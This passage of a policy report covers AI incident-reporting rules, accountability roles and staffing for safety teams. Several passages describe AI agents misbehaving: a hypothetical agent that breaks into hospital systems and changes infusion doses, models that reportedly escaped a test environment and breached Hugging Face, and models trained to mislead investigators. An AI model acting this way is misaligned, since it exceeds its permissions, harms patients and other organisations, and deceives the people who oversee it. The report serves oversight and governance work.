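| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, but high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | 2 days |
| | | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | | Other serious incidents | Same | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers it | 24 hours |
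| | | Other critical safety incidents | Same | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Developer determines that one occurred | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Varies with the statute's wording | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | In force | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | Public company decides that the incident is material | 4 business days |

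### One incident against every clock

The methotrexate case would trigger very few of these reporting deadlines. If the family lived in the EU and the chatbot ran on one of the most powerful models, the father's hospital stay would probably count as serious harm to health, and a developer that had signed the code would have 15 days to report it. In California and New York, nobody would have to report it, because bad advice from a chatbot doesn't count as a loss of control and a single poisoning doesn't count as a catastrophe.

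A more serious hypothetical case would start nearly all of them. A large developer that has signed the EU code sells an AI agent, built on a model above California's threshold, to manage supplies for hospitals in California, New York and Portugal. In January 2027, without being told to, the agent breaks into the hospitals' medication systems and changes the doses on infusion pumps. Several patients fall ill, and the Portuguese hospital permanently loses records it needs to run its wards. At 5.30 pm on Friday 15 January, an engineer in the developer's New York office confirms from the logs that the agent was responsible, while some of the pumps are still running.

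- **Saturday 16 January, 5.30 pm.** The developer must have told an authority in California, because patients are in imminent danger.
- **Sunday 17 January.** The first report to the AI Office is due under the code, counting calendar days, if the Portuguese hospital's loss counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Monday 18 January, 5.30 pm.** New York's 72 hours end, on a federal holiday.
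- **Monday 25 January.** If the developer is a public company and decided on Tuesday 19 January that the incident was material, its notice to investors is due.
- **Saturday 30 January.** California's ordinary 15 days end.

Article 73 adds nothing in January 2027, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

A team that worked only office hours would leave on Friday evening and return at 9 am on Tuesday, more than 87 hours later, after the first three deadlines had passed. The 24-hour limit therefore requires cover every day of the year, from more than one person. Within a day, an engineer has to confirm what the agent did, someone with medical knowledge has to judge the danger, a lawyer has to work out which authorities to tell, and someone with the power to shut the agent down has to be reachable by phone. They can be on call at home, but the company needs a deputy for each of them.

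Unlike the drug rules, the American AI laws may give a company more time to report an incident if it leaves its inbox unread. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one occurred. If the Californian hospital had emailed the developer's support desk on Friday morning and nobody had read the message until Tuesday, the developer could argue that it discovered nothing before Tuesday.

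Emergencies like this will also be rare. The law requires round-the-clock cover for a few events, but the team will spend most of its hours on reports like the daughter's, which often have no legal deadline.

### The White House accord

Six companies have also made promises directly to the US government. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Fischer and Presta report that the signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits.

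*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies in the voluntary accord have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose staff and auditors before they know what standards those people will apply.

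Checking whether a company has a safety team is easy, but finding out whether the team has enough people, or any authority over products, takes an audit. A team set up to control models inside the company would not necessarily read what users send in.

### The key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, though the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. The NSA's announcement (2026) goes further. It notes that incidents can also happen after deployment and urges every organisation that uses such systems to adopt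 the practices.

Four of the recommendations bear directly on the handling of reports.

**Severity scoring.** Developers should have clear criteria and scores for incidents and near misses. The agencies do not supply a scale, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Each company will have to write its own, so two companies may rate the same incident differently.

Developers should run drills in detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. Because the drills include reporting, lawyers and communications staff have to take part as well as engineers.

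The agencies recommend that developers set up channels to receive reports of incidents and information from affected outsiders. Of the four recommendations, this is the closest to the intake function, although the agencies are thinking more of people harmed by a runaway agent than of dissatisfied users.

Developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, so someone needs to know beforehand whom to contact. Fischer and Presta report that when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox.

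The agencies also want executives to be briefed on the risks before a decision to pause or restart a project, and to be personally involved in making it (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). That puts a senior person in the decision-maker's role. The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read. Following the advice would take more human reviewers, but the agencies do not estimate how many.

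The guidance defines incidents narrowly. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's rules or safeguards. The hospital agent fits this definition, but the chatbot that recommended daily methotrexate does not, because it only gave a wrong answer to a question. A developer that built its reporting system on this guidance alone would have no severity score for harm from wrong answers, which is the most common kind.

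NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. The main finding on roles is that the division of work is still unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice announcing the report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. In the methotrexate case, the chatbot's developer and the telehealth company could each assume that the other had reported the poisoning.

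Slides from the workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments about what goes wrong. A lawyer can manage the reporting, but information sharing needs someone who understands the failure well enough to explain it to a competitor's engineers.

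### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. That is a natural reading of the law, because nobody died or was injured, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

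EU law is harder to interpret. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but that does not prove that it had to. Fischer and Presta think the EU AI Act arguably does not cover the breach, because it caused no death, injury or serious harm to property, disrupted no critical infrastructure and infringed no fundamental rights. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

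Much depends on whether a cyberattack can be a serious incident when the only damage is to another company's systems. The Act's definition does not mention cyberattacks. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think this exemption puts the whole episode outside the Act.

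The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Those cases may settle whether the Act requires developers to report. On the Act's wording alone, those who doubt that it does have the stronger argument, but a company that has signed the code would find it hard to explain why it didn't report. Until a court or the Commission decides, reporting is safer. Developers therefore need someone with the authority to send a notice within days, before lawyers have agreed on whether the law requires one.

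### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, treats the breach as evidence that the rules are too narrow. California's law did not require a report, and the EU's does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
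3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its source
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. encourage early and candid reports by testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that come forward
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

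Nearly all of these would add to the developer's work, and near misses would probably add the most. If AI had the ratio of near misses to harmful events that Wei and Heim cite, a developer that now files one report a year might have to file hundreds, and regulators would have to read them. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that rules on reporting cyber incidents should be tied to the public purpose they serve. By that test, a near miss that other developers can learn from should be reported, but it may need only a short form and a monthly deadline.

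Other critics think that rules aimed at the largest developers will miss much of the danger, however many events they cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's law rather than to GovAI, but several of its objections apply to both. A threshold based on computing power does not account for how much freedom an agent has, what tools it can use or where it works. Developers cannot see what happens to a model after they release it for anyone to download, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole chain of companies that build on a model. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Independent investigators would then have to rely on logs and other records more than on the model's own account.

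Matias and Zhang also argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI's safe harbour is one remedy, but Matias and Zhang prefer to make reports cheaper to file and to set strong standards on conflicts of interest. Neither remedy would help much unless companies could agree on what a report should contain, and Matias and Zhang point out that no standards for AI incidents exist yet.

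GovAI's proposals on preserving data and tracing agents are the easiest to defend, because developers need logs to reproduce any flaw, even one they don't have to report. The case for requiring near-miss reports is weaker until somebody measures how many there would be and how long each would take to handle.

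## Whether one named person should answer for safety reports

AI developers in the EU, California and New York are free to decide who answers for safety reports. A developer could choose the product's manager, a committee, a separate risk department or one named person with a deputy. The arguments favour naming one person to answer for the whole process, provided on-call staff can restrict a model without asking that person first. The evidence that naming someone prevents harm is much weaker, and most of it comes from banks.

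### Product managers, committees and three lines of defence

In the methotrexate case, the manager of the chatbot's health features is an obvious candidate to answer for the report, because they know the product and direct the engineers. But the manager may lose users and revenue by blocking dosage answers. And if the telehealth company's app runs on the same model, a manager responsible only for the developer's own app has little reason to deal with the flaw in the telehealth app.

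A committee can bring a pharmacist, an engineer and a lawyer together, and a single sales target is less likely to sway it. But waiting for it to meet can delay a response, and each member can assume that another is following up. A UK parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis partly by "hiding behind collective decision-making". The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's view that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Committees are better suited to decisions that can wait a week, such as which severity scale to adopt.

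Many large companies use a model called the *three lines of defence*. In this model, the teams that build and sell a product also manage its risks. Separate risk staff advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, who report to the board, independently check whether the arrangement works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could adopt the model. Managers of individual AI products or research projects would hold the lowest level of responsibility, and executives such as the chief technology officer the highest. A chief risk officer would report to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility similarly.

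Under this model, the health team would fix the methotrexate flaw, risk staff could dispute its severity rating, and auditors would later check whether reports like the daughter's had reached a pharmacist. Each group could catch another's mistakes. But Schuett also reviews the model's failures in finance, where product teams put profit ahead of risk, and risk staff were too close to those teams or lacked the skill to challenge them. Risk staff may also see only what the product teams choose to show them. Other critics warn that the model gives a false sense of security, because no one is really in charge when several people share the role.

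Schuett thinks the model can withstand these criticisms, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but this is weak evidence that it works because companies may have copied one another. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though a fall in perceived risk may not mean a fall in harm.

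A company with three lines of defence still has to decide which person in them is responsible for the daughter's message. That person is probably best placed among the risk staff, where they would not report to the health product's manager.

### What a named person adds

The main benefit is that every report has an owner. AI makes this harder than usual because several companies may have contributed to one answer. Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong?* (2026) describes how the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. A named person at the chatbot's developer could not settle who was liable for the poisoning, but they would have to find out what happened to the report, even if the telehealth company seemed to be dealing with it.

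Naming one person also gives regulators a contact. In March 2023 the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ) sent a questionnaire to the QPPV of every company licensed to sell medicines in the Netherlands, according to its *Risk assessment questionnaire*. The inspectorate used the companies' risk scores to decide which to inspect first. UK bank supervisors increasingly ask which senior manager will deal with each key risk. In an internal Prudential Regulation Authority survey in 2019, about 70% of supervisors said the rules on named managers had helped them hold individuals to account.

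Supporters also hope that a named person will overrule commercial pressure. The person's ability to resist the sales department depends on who sets their pay, who can dismiss them and whether they can reach the board without going through the product's manager. The title alone does not give them the power to overrule it. Even the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) cannot withdraw a medicine alone.

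### Objections and replies

A company could name someone to answer for safety reports but give them no staff, budget or say over the product. EU drug law addresses this risk by creating a specialist post and requiring the company to give its holder enough authority. In UK banking, the Senior Managers Regime instead assigns responsibility to people who already have power, so the head of finance answers for a bank's finances. Such executives can move money and staff themselves, but they have other goals to meet. A specialist has fewer conflicts of interest but must ask others for those resources. An AI developer could combine the two approaches by naming a specialist to run the process and an executive who must answer the specialist's requests for staff in writing. All six financial authorities in a comparison by the Bank for International Settlements supported individual accountability with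 other measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and guidance on pay.

The company may also use the named person as a scapegoat, dismissing them after an incident without fixing its causes. Fear of this can change how people work. *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports interviews with senior insiders about the UK's accountability regime, some of whom described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. After a first complaint about a medical answer, a named person at an AI company might likewise consult a lawyer before a pharmacist, or block all medical answers.

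One remedy is to judge people by what they could have done with the resources they had. UK senior managers must take "reasonable steps", which is a fairer test than whether something went wrong. The company should also record every request for staff or restrictions that it refuses, so that whoever refused it can be held responsible. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees noticed clearer records of decisions under the UK regime. The board should remain responsible too, and most of those the Prudential Regulation Authority consulted saw individual and board accountability as complementary.

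Critics also worry about bottlenecks. *Matching safety to access*, a case study of drug safety in Kenya, found that multinational drug companies had put one person in charge of more than 25 countries. One interviewee covered 42. Nobody can read every report from 42 countries, but a named person can still answer for the process by delegating most cases, reviewing only disputes and the most serious reports, and having a deputy with the same powers. Delegation can go too far, though. Cencora's *Five frequent inspection findings and the role of the QPPV* lists a lack of full oversight of safety processes as one of the five. Cencora sells services to drug companies, so its list is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

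The last objection is that one person cannot cover unrelated kinds of harm. This objection is stronger for AI than for medicines. A QPPV deals only with harm from medicines, but an AI developer might receive the methotrexate report, a report of a break-in by an agent and a complaint about discrimination in one morning. Banks have had a milder version of this problem. About two years into the UK regime, IFLR's *PRIMER* reported that some managers had left because they could not oversee everything in their remit. Some years later, Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little effect from the regime on recruitment or retention.

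The named person can rely on a pharmacist to judge the danger of methotrexate, but must make sure that this happens in time. Drug law similarly allows a QPPV without medical training to rely on someone who has it. But a person who cannot follow the pharmacist's reasoning will not notice when the pharmacist is wrong. A large developer should therefore have separate leads for health, security and other major kinds of harm, and one person above them who assigns any report that does not clearly belong to one lead.

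### Evidence from drug companies and banks

There is little survey evidence on whether QPPVs think they have enough authority or time. The Kenyan interviews show how broad one person's responsibilities can become, but not whether reports were lost as a result. No published study appears to compare drug companies that have a QPPV with companies that do not. Every drug company in the EU has one, and American companies work under different reporting rules, so a comparison between the two would be hard to interpret.

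Researchers have studied banks more closely. Under the UK regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions concerned. A sample of that size can still be informative if the regulator chose it well. The bigger problem is that firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked, and the regulator urges caution for that reason.

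The Banking Standards Board avoided that problem by surveying employees. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and in 2019, 66% did. The survey covered a wider range of employees over those years, which may explain part of the rise. The effect may also be weaker among less senior staff. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and found more caution about risk but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. This matters for safety reports because junior staff usually read them first.

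Australia adopted a similar regime for banks. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They interviewed both the accountable executives and the people who reported to them, which makes the results more credible than the executives' accounts alone. They concluded that the regime made executives feel more accountable, and that this led them to manage risk more actively and carefully. Early findings from the same research, described by Sheedy, are also relevant to the concern about overloading one person. Feeling accountable was not associated with excessive stress at work, but executives were more stressed where they saw a gap between what the organisation said it valued and what it did.

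None of these studies compares similar banks with and without named managers. The UK regime began covering banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, which would have allowed such a comparison, though an imperfect one because insurers had a similar interim regime. No published study seems to have attempted it. The evidence supports the view that naming people makes executives feel responsible and probably improves their records, but it is unknown whether fewer customers are harmed.

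After ten years of experience with the regime, the UK government decided to keep individual accountability but reduce the paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) sets a target of halving the regime's burden. The government intends to remove the yearly certification of staff below senior managers from statute. At some firms, this certification meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents said it had become a formality. An AI developer that copies the regime should name a few senior people and not certify every triage worker.

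### Who may restrict a model at night

Suppose the hospital pharmacist's email about methotrexate arrives at 11.40 pm on a Saturday. The triage worker on call wakes an engineer, who reproduces the flaw. Someone now has to decide whether to block dosage answers before morning.

The most detailed public scheme of roles for such a decision is in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open. The framework gives each activity one accountable role, which makes the final decision. Other roles are responsible for doing the work, consulted for advice or informed of what happens. The *incident commander* runs the response to a particular incident.

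| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate externally | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
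| Write the final review | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

Under this scheme the commander could order the model offline on Saturday night, and the engineer would do it without the product manager's consent. The commander should have that authority. Commanders can take turns, and the permanent named person, whose role is separate, makes sure that every shift has one.

The scheme has four weaknesses when applied to the methotrexate report. Neither it nor the framework's suggested response team includes a medical expert. Legal staff must be consulted before a shutdown, which could delay the decision if the lawyer is asleep. A separate table makes product managers accountable for setting severity and priority in response plans, so the people with most to lose from a restriction could influence which reports wake the commander. And the table assigns nobody the decision to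 switch a model back on, though the framework recommends "leadership approval" at key stages of recovery.

These weaknesses arise partly because the Coalition for Secure AI wrote mainly for people defending systems against attack, and offers the first table as an example to adapt. Slides in NIST's *AI Incident Response* propose separate guidance for attacks on AI and for harm from misuse and malfunction.

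A developer could adapt the scheme to the methotrexate report as follows. The time limits are illustrative.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Block dosage answers for now | Commander on call, with medical advice if anyone answers within 30 minutes | Named person, product manager and lawyer, the same night |
| Withdraw all medical advice | Named person or deputy | Chief executive and affected business customers |
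| Take the whole model offline | Chief executive or the executive on call; the commander, if lives are at risk and neither answers | The board and all business customers |
| Lift a restriction | Named person or deputy, after new tests and a written medical opinion | Everyone who was told of the restriction |
| Overrule the named person | Chief executive, in writing | The board's risk committee |

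More disruptive restrictions should normally require approval from someone more senior. The commander can block dosage answers without permission, because a mistaken block deprives some patients of correct information for a night, while a mistaken delay could kill someone. Taking the whole model offline could disable tools that hospitals depend on, so the commander may do that without approval only as a last resort.

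Lifting a restriction should be harder than imposing one, because by then there is time to test. The product manager may ask for a restriction to be lifted but may not order it. The named person should review every emergency block within 72 hours, so that a hasty filter does not stay for months without review. If the review is late, the block should stay in place, because otherwise the delay would let the chatbot go back to recommending the daily dose.

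That night, the engineer first copies the logs and records the model version, since the Coalition for Secure AI advises preserving evidence before containing an incident. The commander cannot reach the on-call pharmacist and orders the block at 12.25 am. The lawyer starts working out whether the EU's 15-day limit applies. Communications staff warn the telehealth company and tell the hospital pharmacist that somebody has acted on the email.

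On Monday the product manager complains that the filter is also blocking correct answers about other drugs. The named person listens to the manager and the company's pharmacist, then keeps the filter in place until the engineers have a narrower one. The chief executive can overrule this decision and restore the answers that afternoon, but the board's risk committee will receive the reasons in writing.

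The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and larger simulations that test escalation. At least one should take place at night with the named person's phone switched off.

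## How to calculate the staff a reporting system needs

To estimate how many people it needs, a developer has to know how many reports reach each stage of handling and how long each one takes there. Multiplying the two and adding up the stages gives the weekly hours of work. Dividing that by the hours one person can spend on reports gives the headcount:

**staff = (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + n₃t₃ + …) ÷ (h × u)**

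Here *n* is the number of cases that reach a stage each week, and *t* is the time each case takes there. One person has *h* productive hours a week, and *u* is the target utilisation, the share of those hours that incoming work should fill.

### A worked example

The inputs below are invented to show the method. A developer would replace them with figures from its own records.

| Stage | Cases a week | Time per case | Hours a week |
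|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 |
| Investigation | 50 | 6 hours | 300 |
| Serious case | 5 | 40 hours | 200 |
| **Total** | | | **667** |

Suppose each person has 30 productive hours a week after meetings, training and leave. The developer would need about 22 people if incoming work filled all those hours, or 28 if it filled 80% of them.

Screening all 1,000 reports takes only a quarter of the hours, and the five serious cases take 30%. The headcount therefore depends heavily on how many reports staff decide to investigate. Doubling the investigations to 100 a week would add 300 hours, or 12 to 13 people at 80% utilisation. Screening each report for 15 minutes instead of 10 would add only 83 hours, which the team would recover if the extra screening prevented 14 investigations.

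The time per case has to include work that comes back, such as the late blood results in the methotrexate case.

### Why a fully loaded team misses deadlines

Twenty-two people have just about enough hours to handle an average week's reports. If they fall behind in a busy week, they have no spare time in later weeks to catch up. Some of them run out of reports in a quiet week, but they cannot save the unused hours for a busy one.

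Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can roughly estimate the delay. In the simplest model, one person handles reports that arrive at random moments and take varying amounts of time. The average wait before work on a report starts is u/(1−u) times the average handling time, where u is utilisation. The wait is 4 handling times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100%, the backlog grows without limit.

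Suppose the chatbot developer has one pharmacist, who spends an average of six hours on each case. With four cases a week, the pharmacist is 80% busy and the average case waits 24 working hours, which is less than a week. Three more cases a month would make the pharmacist 95% busy and raise the average wait to 114 working hours, or nearly four weeks. A 15-day legal deadline would pass before the pharmacist opened the average case. If every case took exactly six hours, the average wait would halve but still be almost two weeks.

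A large team can run closer to its limit, because a report has to wait only when everyone is busy. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, set out the usual rule, which is to hire for the average workload and add a safety margin proportional to its square root:

**staff = R + β√R**

*R* is the number of people the average workload would keep fully busy, and a higher *β* means fewer reports have to wait. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (2016) uses the same rule to work out how many nurses a hospital needs.

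In the example, R is about 22, and a β of 1.2 gives 28 people. With the same β, a workload of 4 needs between six and seven people, who would be busy about 62% of the time, and a workload of 100 needs 112 people, who would be busy 89% of the time. A flat target of 80% therefore leaves too little spare capacity in a team of five and more than necessary in a team of a hundred.

The figure of 28 also assumes that anyone on the team can do any of the work, in which case reports would hardly wait at all. But a screener cannot interpret blood results, and a security engineer cannot decide whether the law requires a report. A developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of specialist. The smallest groups will usually need the most spare capacity. For example, adding a second pharmacist may shorten delays more than adding five screeners.

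Staff can use slack time for work that they can drop when reports come in, such as updating procedures or rechecking reports that a colleague dismissed.

### When reports suddenly double

Suppose a newspaper writes about the methotrexate answer and the developer receives 2,000 reports a week instead of 1,000. If the extra reports all describe a flaw that staff are already investigating, only the screening hours double. The total rises to 833 hours, just under the 840 that 28 people can work.

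If a faulty new model has caused the increase, investigations and serious cases may double too. The work then comes to 1,333 hours a week, 493 more than the team can handle. Once reports return to normal, the team has 173 spare hours a week, so it needs nearly three weeks to clear the backlog from each week of the surge. A team of 22 would never catch up without overtime or help from other departments.

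Few developers could justify employing enough people to handle twice the normal load. A developer can instead train staff elsewhere in the company to do first screening, and agree beforehand which work will stop during a surge.

### The cost of finding rare cases

In the example, five of every 1,000 reports are serious, a *prevalence* of 0.5%. Suppose screening catches 90% of the serious cases (its *sensitivity*) and correctly dismisses 95% of the rest (its *specificity*). Even at these rates, it wrongly flags 5% of the 995 other reports, which is about 50 false alarms a week, against 4.5 real cases. Precision is about 8%, so staff have to investigate 12 flagged reports to find one serious case, which takes 72 hours at six hours per investigation.

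The developer can make the screening stricter or more lenient. The error rates in this table are again invented, but any screening method involves a similar trade-off.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reports flagged a week | Precision | Investigation hours a week | Serious cases missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 99% | 13 | 26% | 81 | 78 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 54 | 8% | 326 | 26 |
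| Lenient | 98% | 80% | 204 | 2% | 1,223 | 5 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one would catch 21 more serious cases a year and require about 37 more people. If those cases include deaths, and catching them would let the developer prevent similar ones, the extra staff may be justified, but few companies would hire them before looking for a method that needs fewer people.

One such method is a short expert check. Under the lenient threshold, a pharmacist or security specialist could spend half an hour on each of the 204 flagged reports before anyone fully investigated them. If the specialists kept 95% of the serious cases and dismissed 90% of the others, about 25 reports would remain. The checks and investigations would take 249 hours a week, fewer than under the middle threshold, and the team would miss 18 serious cases a year instead of 26. This works only if the specialists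 can recognise the reports that are hardest to judge.

Measuring the misses also takes a lot of time. Under the middle threshold, screeners dismiss about 1,900 reports for every serious case they overlook. Rereading that many at 10 minutes each would take 315 hours. A developer can't know its screeners' sensitivity without rechecking dismissed reports, and will learn it only slowly if it rechecks a small sample.

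An average sensitivity can also hide poor detection of the most severe cases. *MADE* (2026), which presents a collection of medical device reports for testing text-sorting software, warns that models may overlook rare but severe events and reports written in unusual ways. A model might well overlook the daughter's two angry sentences.

The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors conversations, on a much larger scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would raise 10,000 false alarms in ten million conversations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that sorting and confirming such alerts takes people considerable time. Reports from people are still needed alongside monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and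 automated monitors reported the rest.

### Cover at night and at weekends

A week has 168 hours. At 30 productive hours per person, a developer needs 5.6 people to keep one seat occupied at all times.

First screening in the example takes 167 hours a week. If one seat were staffed around the clock, the person in it would be busy more than 99% of the time, and the average report would wait about 21 hours under the simple queueing formula. With two seats, which take about 11 people to staff, the average wait would fall to around three minutes.

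An on-call rota takes much less staff time than seats that are always occupied, because people on call can sleep or do other work until someone needs them. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, limits on-call duty to 25% of an engineer's time. With two people always on call, a team needs at least eight engineers, each on duty one week in four. This duty takes up the time of at most two full-time people, while keeping two seats always occupied takes 11. A rota with one person on call at a time needs four people under the same limit.

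Those eight engineers need enough other work to justify employing them. An article from USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems, describes this as a common problem. Teams often took on several services to justify their size, and some of those services differed so much that being on call for all of them was mentally taxing. An AI developer may have the same problem with medical staff. A rota of four pharmacists makes little sense if there is daily work for only one, so a small developer would probably do better to pay an outside medical service for night cover.

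On-call duty also works only if calls are rare. Google's *On-Call* sets a target of at most two incidents per shift. Flagged reports would lead to about eight calls a day under the middle threshold in the table and about two under the strict one. A developer could therefore use the strict threshold to decide which reports justify waking someone and a more lenient one to decide which reports staff investigate in the morning. A person or a program still has to screen reports overnight to identify those that require a call.

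### Narrower duties and lighter handling

A developer or a government can also reduce the workload by asking for fewer reports. Gailmard and colleagues argue that over-broad legal duties bury real threats under low-priority reports and may lead companies to comply only superficially. They recommend a tiered system in which reporting is at first mandatory only for severe, narrowly defined events and voluntary for lesser harms. Regulators would review the criteria regularly and widen them as they gained capacity. Gailmard and colleagues cite the FDA's Sentinel programme for monitoring medicines, which began with narrow criteria and expanded later.

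The prevalence calculation supports part of this argument. If a broader duty brings in mostly minor events, prevalence falls and staff must do more reviews to find each serious case. If prevalence were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the same screening would have a precision of under 2%, so staff would investigate 56 reports for each serious case they found.

The main objection to narrow reporting duties is that they leave out near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. According to Sidhu and colleagues, some researchers would make reporting compulsory for all incidents and near misses. Others point out that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

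Voluntary reporting might fill the gap, but its record is mixed. Wei and Heim report that the US aviation industry's confidential safety reporting system has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join as readily as airlines did, because the developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information.

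The way staff handle near misses affects the workload more than the decision to collect them. At the upper estimate of 300 near misses per harmful event, the five serious cases a week in the example would imply 1,500 near misses. Investigating each one for six hours would take 375 people at 80% utilisation, while recording each on a short form in 10 minutes would take about ten people. A developer can therefore accept near-miss reports from anyone, log them briefly and investigate only those that form a pattern. Governments have a stronger reason than developers to start with narrow reporting duties, because each mandatory report takes up time at both the company and the agency.

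The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software security flaws, adopted tiers because submissions outgrew what its staff could handle. Staff used to add details such as severity scores to every entry. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), which runs the database. Staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

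Since April 2026, NIST has added details only to entries that meet its priority criteria. It lists the rest as lowest priority and has moved most of the backlog to "not scheduled". It has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that already have one. These tiers made the workload manageable, but NIST admits that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large impact. Users can email to ask for an entry to be processed, so some dangerous flaws may wait until someone outside NIST notices them.

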